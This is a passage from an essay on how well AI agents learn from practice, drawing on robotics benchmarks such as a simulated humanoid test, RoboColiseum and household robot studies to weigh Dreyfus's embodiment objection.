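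The two also differ in the feedback they give. A player of *Earthborne Rangers* has to work out which achievements count and why the last playthrough went badly, whereas the judge in *EdgeBench* may report exactly which part of the work scored poorly. In one *EdgeBench* case study, an agent reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions. Only 27 of them noticeably improved its best score, but the agent used feedback on each component to decide where to look next.

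Together, the results suggest that agents in late 2026 learn from repeated attempts when they get clear feedback and can keep their records, but learn much less when they have to decide for themselves what to remember. None of these three tests lasts for months, so an agent could do well on all of them and still become unreliable after a year of varied work.

### A simulated humanoid robot

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 25 November 2026) introduced a test of learning from practice in a simulated physical world. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives each model control of a virtual Unitree G1 humanoid robot for ten household and industrial tasks. The model practices each task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then faces ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details.

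The robot has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. The model writes programs to move it, while separate software keeps it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first of nine models with 71.0 points out of 100, including partial credit, and fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 followed with 57.5. The older GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 and Fable 5.1 scored 29.1.

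All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. GPT-6.2 Astra also got full marks for playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes in the rack between them. When a model put a box on a shelf, the robot held it between its palms and never closed its fingers around it. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although they had information that it was fragile.

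### Failures of control and failures to learn

A robot that can't pick up a shirt may have learned nothing from practice, or it may have learned what to do but lack a hand or software that can do it. Only the first is a failure of adaptability. A person wearing thick mittens would struggle to load a washing machine, but we wouldn't conclude that she was a slow learner.

An experiment with real robot arms shows how much the controls can affect a model's performance. According to Laurente-Ticong, a group called Robocurve had the model Astra stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, in a median of four minutes, and the average cost per attempt fell from about $164 to $13. The model was the same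 in both cases, so at least half of the original failures were probably due to the controls.

Another failure looks more like missing knowledge. In RoboColiseum, a simulated test of robot control, models had to lift a pot with two arms. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, reports that a model recognized the pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the instructions told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot without trouble, so the arms were clearly good enough. The model had failed to see how the pot could be lifted. Dreyfus thought people learn this kind of thing through their bodies, but one sentence of instruction was enough to correct the model.

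Memory within a task also matters. In the same test, Astra put blocks into a box in all four layouts when it could see a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without the record. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating a placement that didn't work. Four layouts are very few, but these repeated failures are what one would expect of an agent that can't remember what it has just tried.

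Researchers can separate the two kinds of failure more carefully by changing one thing at a time. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models several bodies, including a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot, with controls ranging from direct motor commands to more general instructions. A model that succeeds with general instructions but fails with motor commands has a problem with control. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) keeps the body the same and varies the experience. Agents attempt 100 advanced tasks, either directly or after practicing two related basic tasks for each, so a difference in body can't explain any improvement after practice.

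It would also help to have a person operate the robot remotely, with the same cameras and controls as the model. If the person couldn't load the washing machine after five practice runs either, the laundry result would be very weak evidence about the models.

### Robots outside the laboratory

Results from homes are much less impressive. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, April 2026) reports that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks, citing Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field.

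Progress since then has been fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) follows five robot tests and finds that the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% between August and November, after rising only from 17% to 25% in the year before. Playground also reports that its measure of relative ability rose more than ninefold in those three months. That measure is based on the odds of beating an older robot controller, so the increase doesn't mean that robots could do nine times as many tasks. For example, a system that starts with even odds and improves them ninefold wins 90% of the time instead of 50%. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are still slow.

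Neither the failure rate nor the index measures how quickly a robot learns in a home it has never entered. A good test would meet the conditions given earlier and take place in homes the robot's developers had never seen, with tasks that depend on the particular house, such as using an old washing machine with a stiff door. The rule against helping the agent would also exclude remote steering. Epoch AI likewise excludes machines that follow scripts or have human operators from its assessment of autonomous robots.

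### Evidence for and against the embodiment objection

Dreyfus objects that a machine needs something very like a human body and upbringing to cope as people do. The failures at grasping fit this view, since touch is hard to learn from text. They would be much stronger evidence if they persisted in machines with good hands, touch sensors and plenty of practice, and if people using the same equipment learned the tasks easily.

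By November, language models held the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. Because these models learned so much from text and pictures, their ranking suggests that practical knowledge doesn't come only from living in a body. On RoboColiseum, however, a specialized controller beat four leading language models at complex movements such as opening doors and pouring. Learning from text and pictures may therefore help more with working out what to do than with moving smoothly.

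The clearest evidence against Dreyfus would be a robot without a humanlike shape or human needs that learned its way around unfamiliar kitchens in about as many attempts as a house guest, and still remembered them a month later. Even if the robot had needed a body and years of practice, it would be evidence against his objection, which holds that adaptability like ours requires a body and a life much like ours.

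Roli and colleagues claim that only a system that maintains itself can discover new affordances. A simulation can't fully test this, because its designers decide what objects exist and how they behave. A real robot that doesn't have to keep itself alive could provide evidence against the claim by repeatedly finding uses for household objects that nobody had taught it. Researchers could look for supporting evidence by building two robots with the same body, software and training, and making only one responsible for its own energy and repairs. If the self-maintaining robot consistently learned a wider range of tasks, self-maintenance would seem to contribute something to learning that ordinary training does not.
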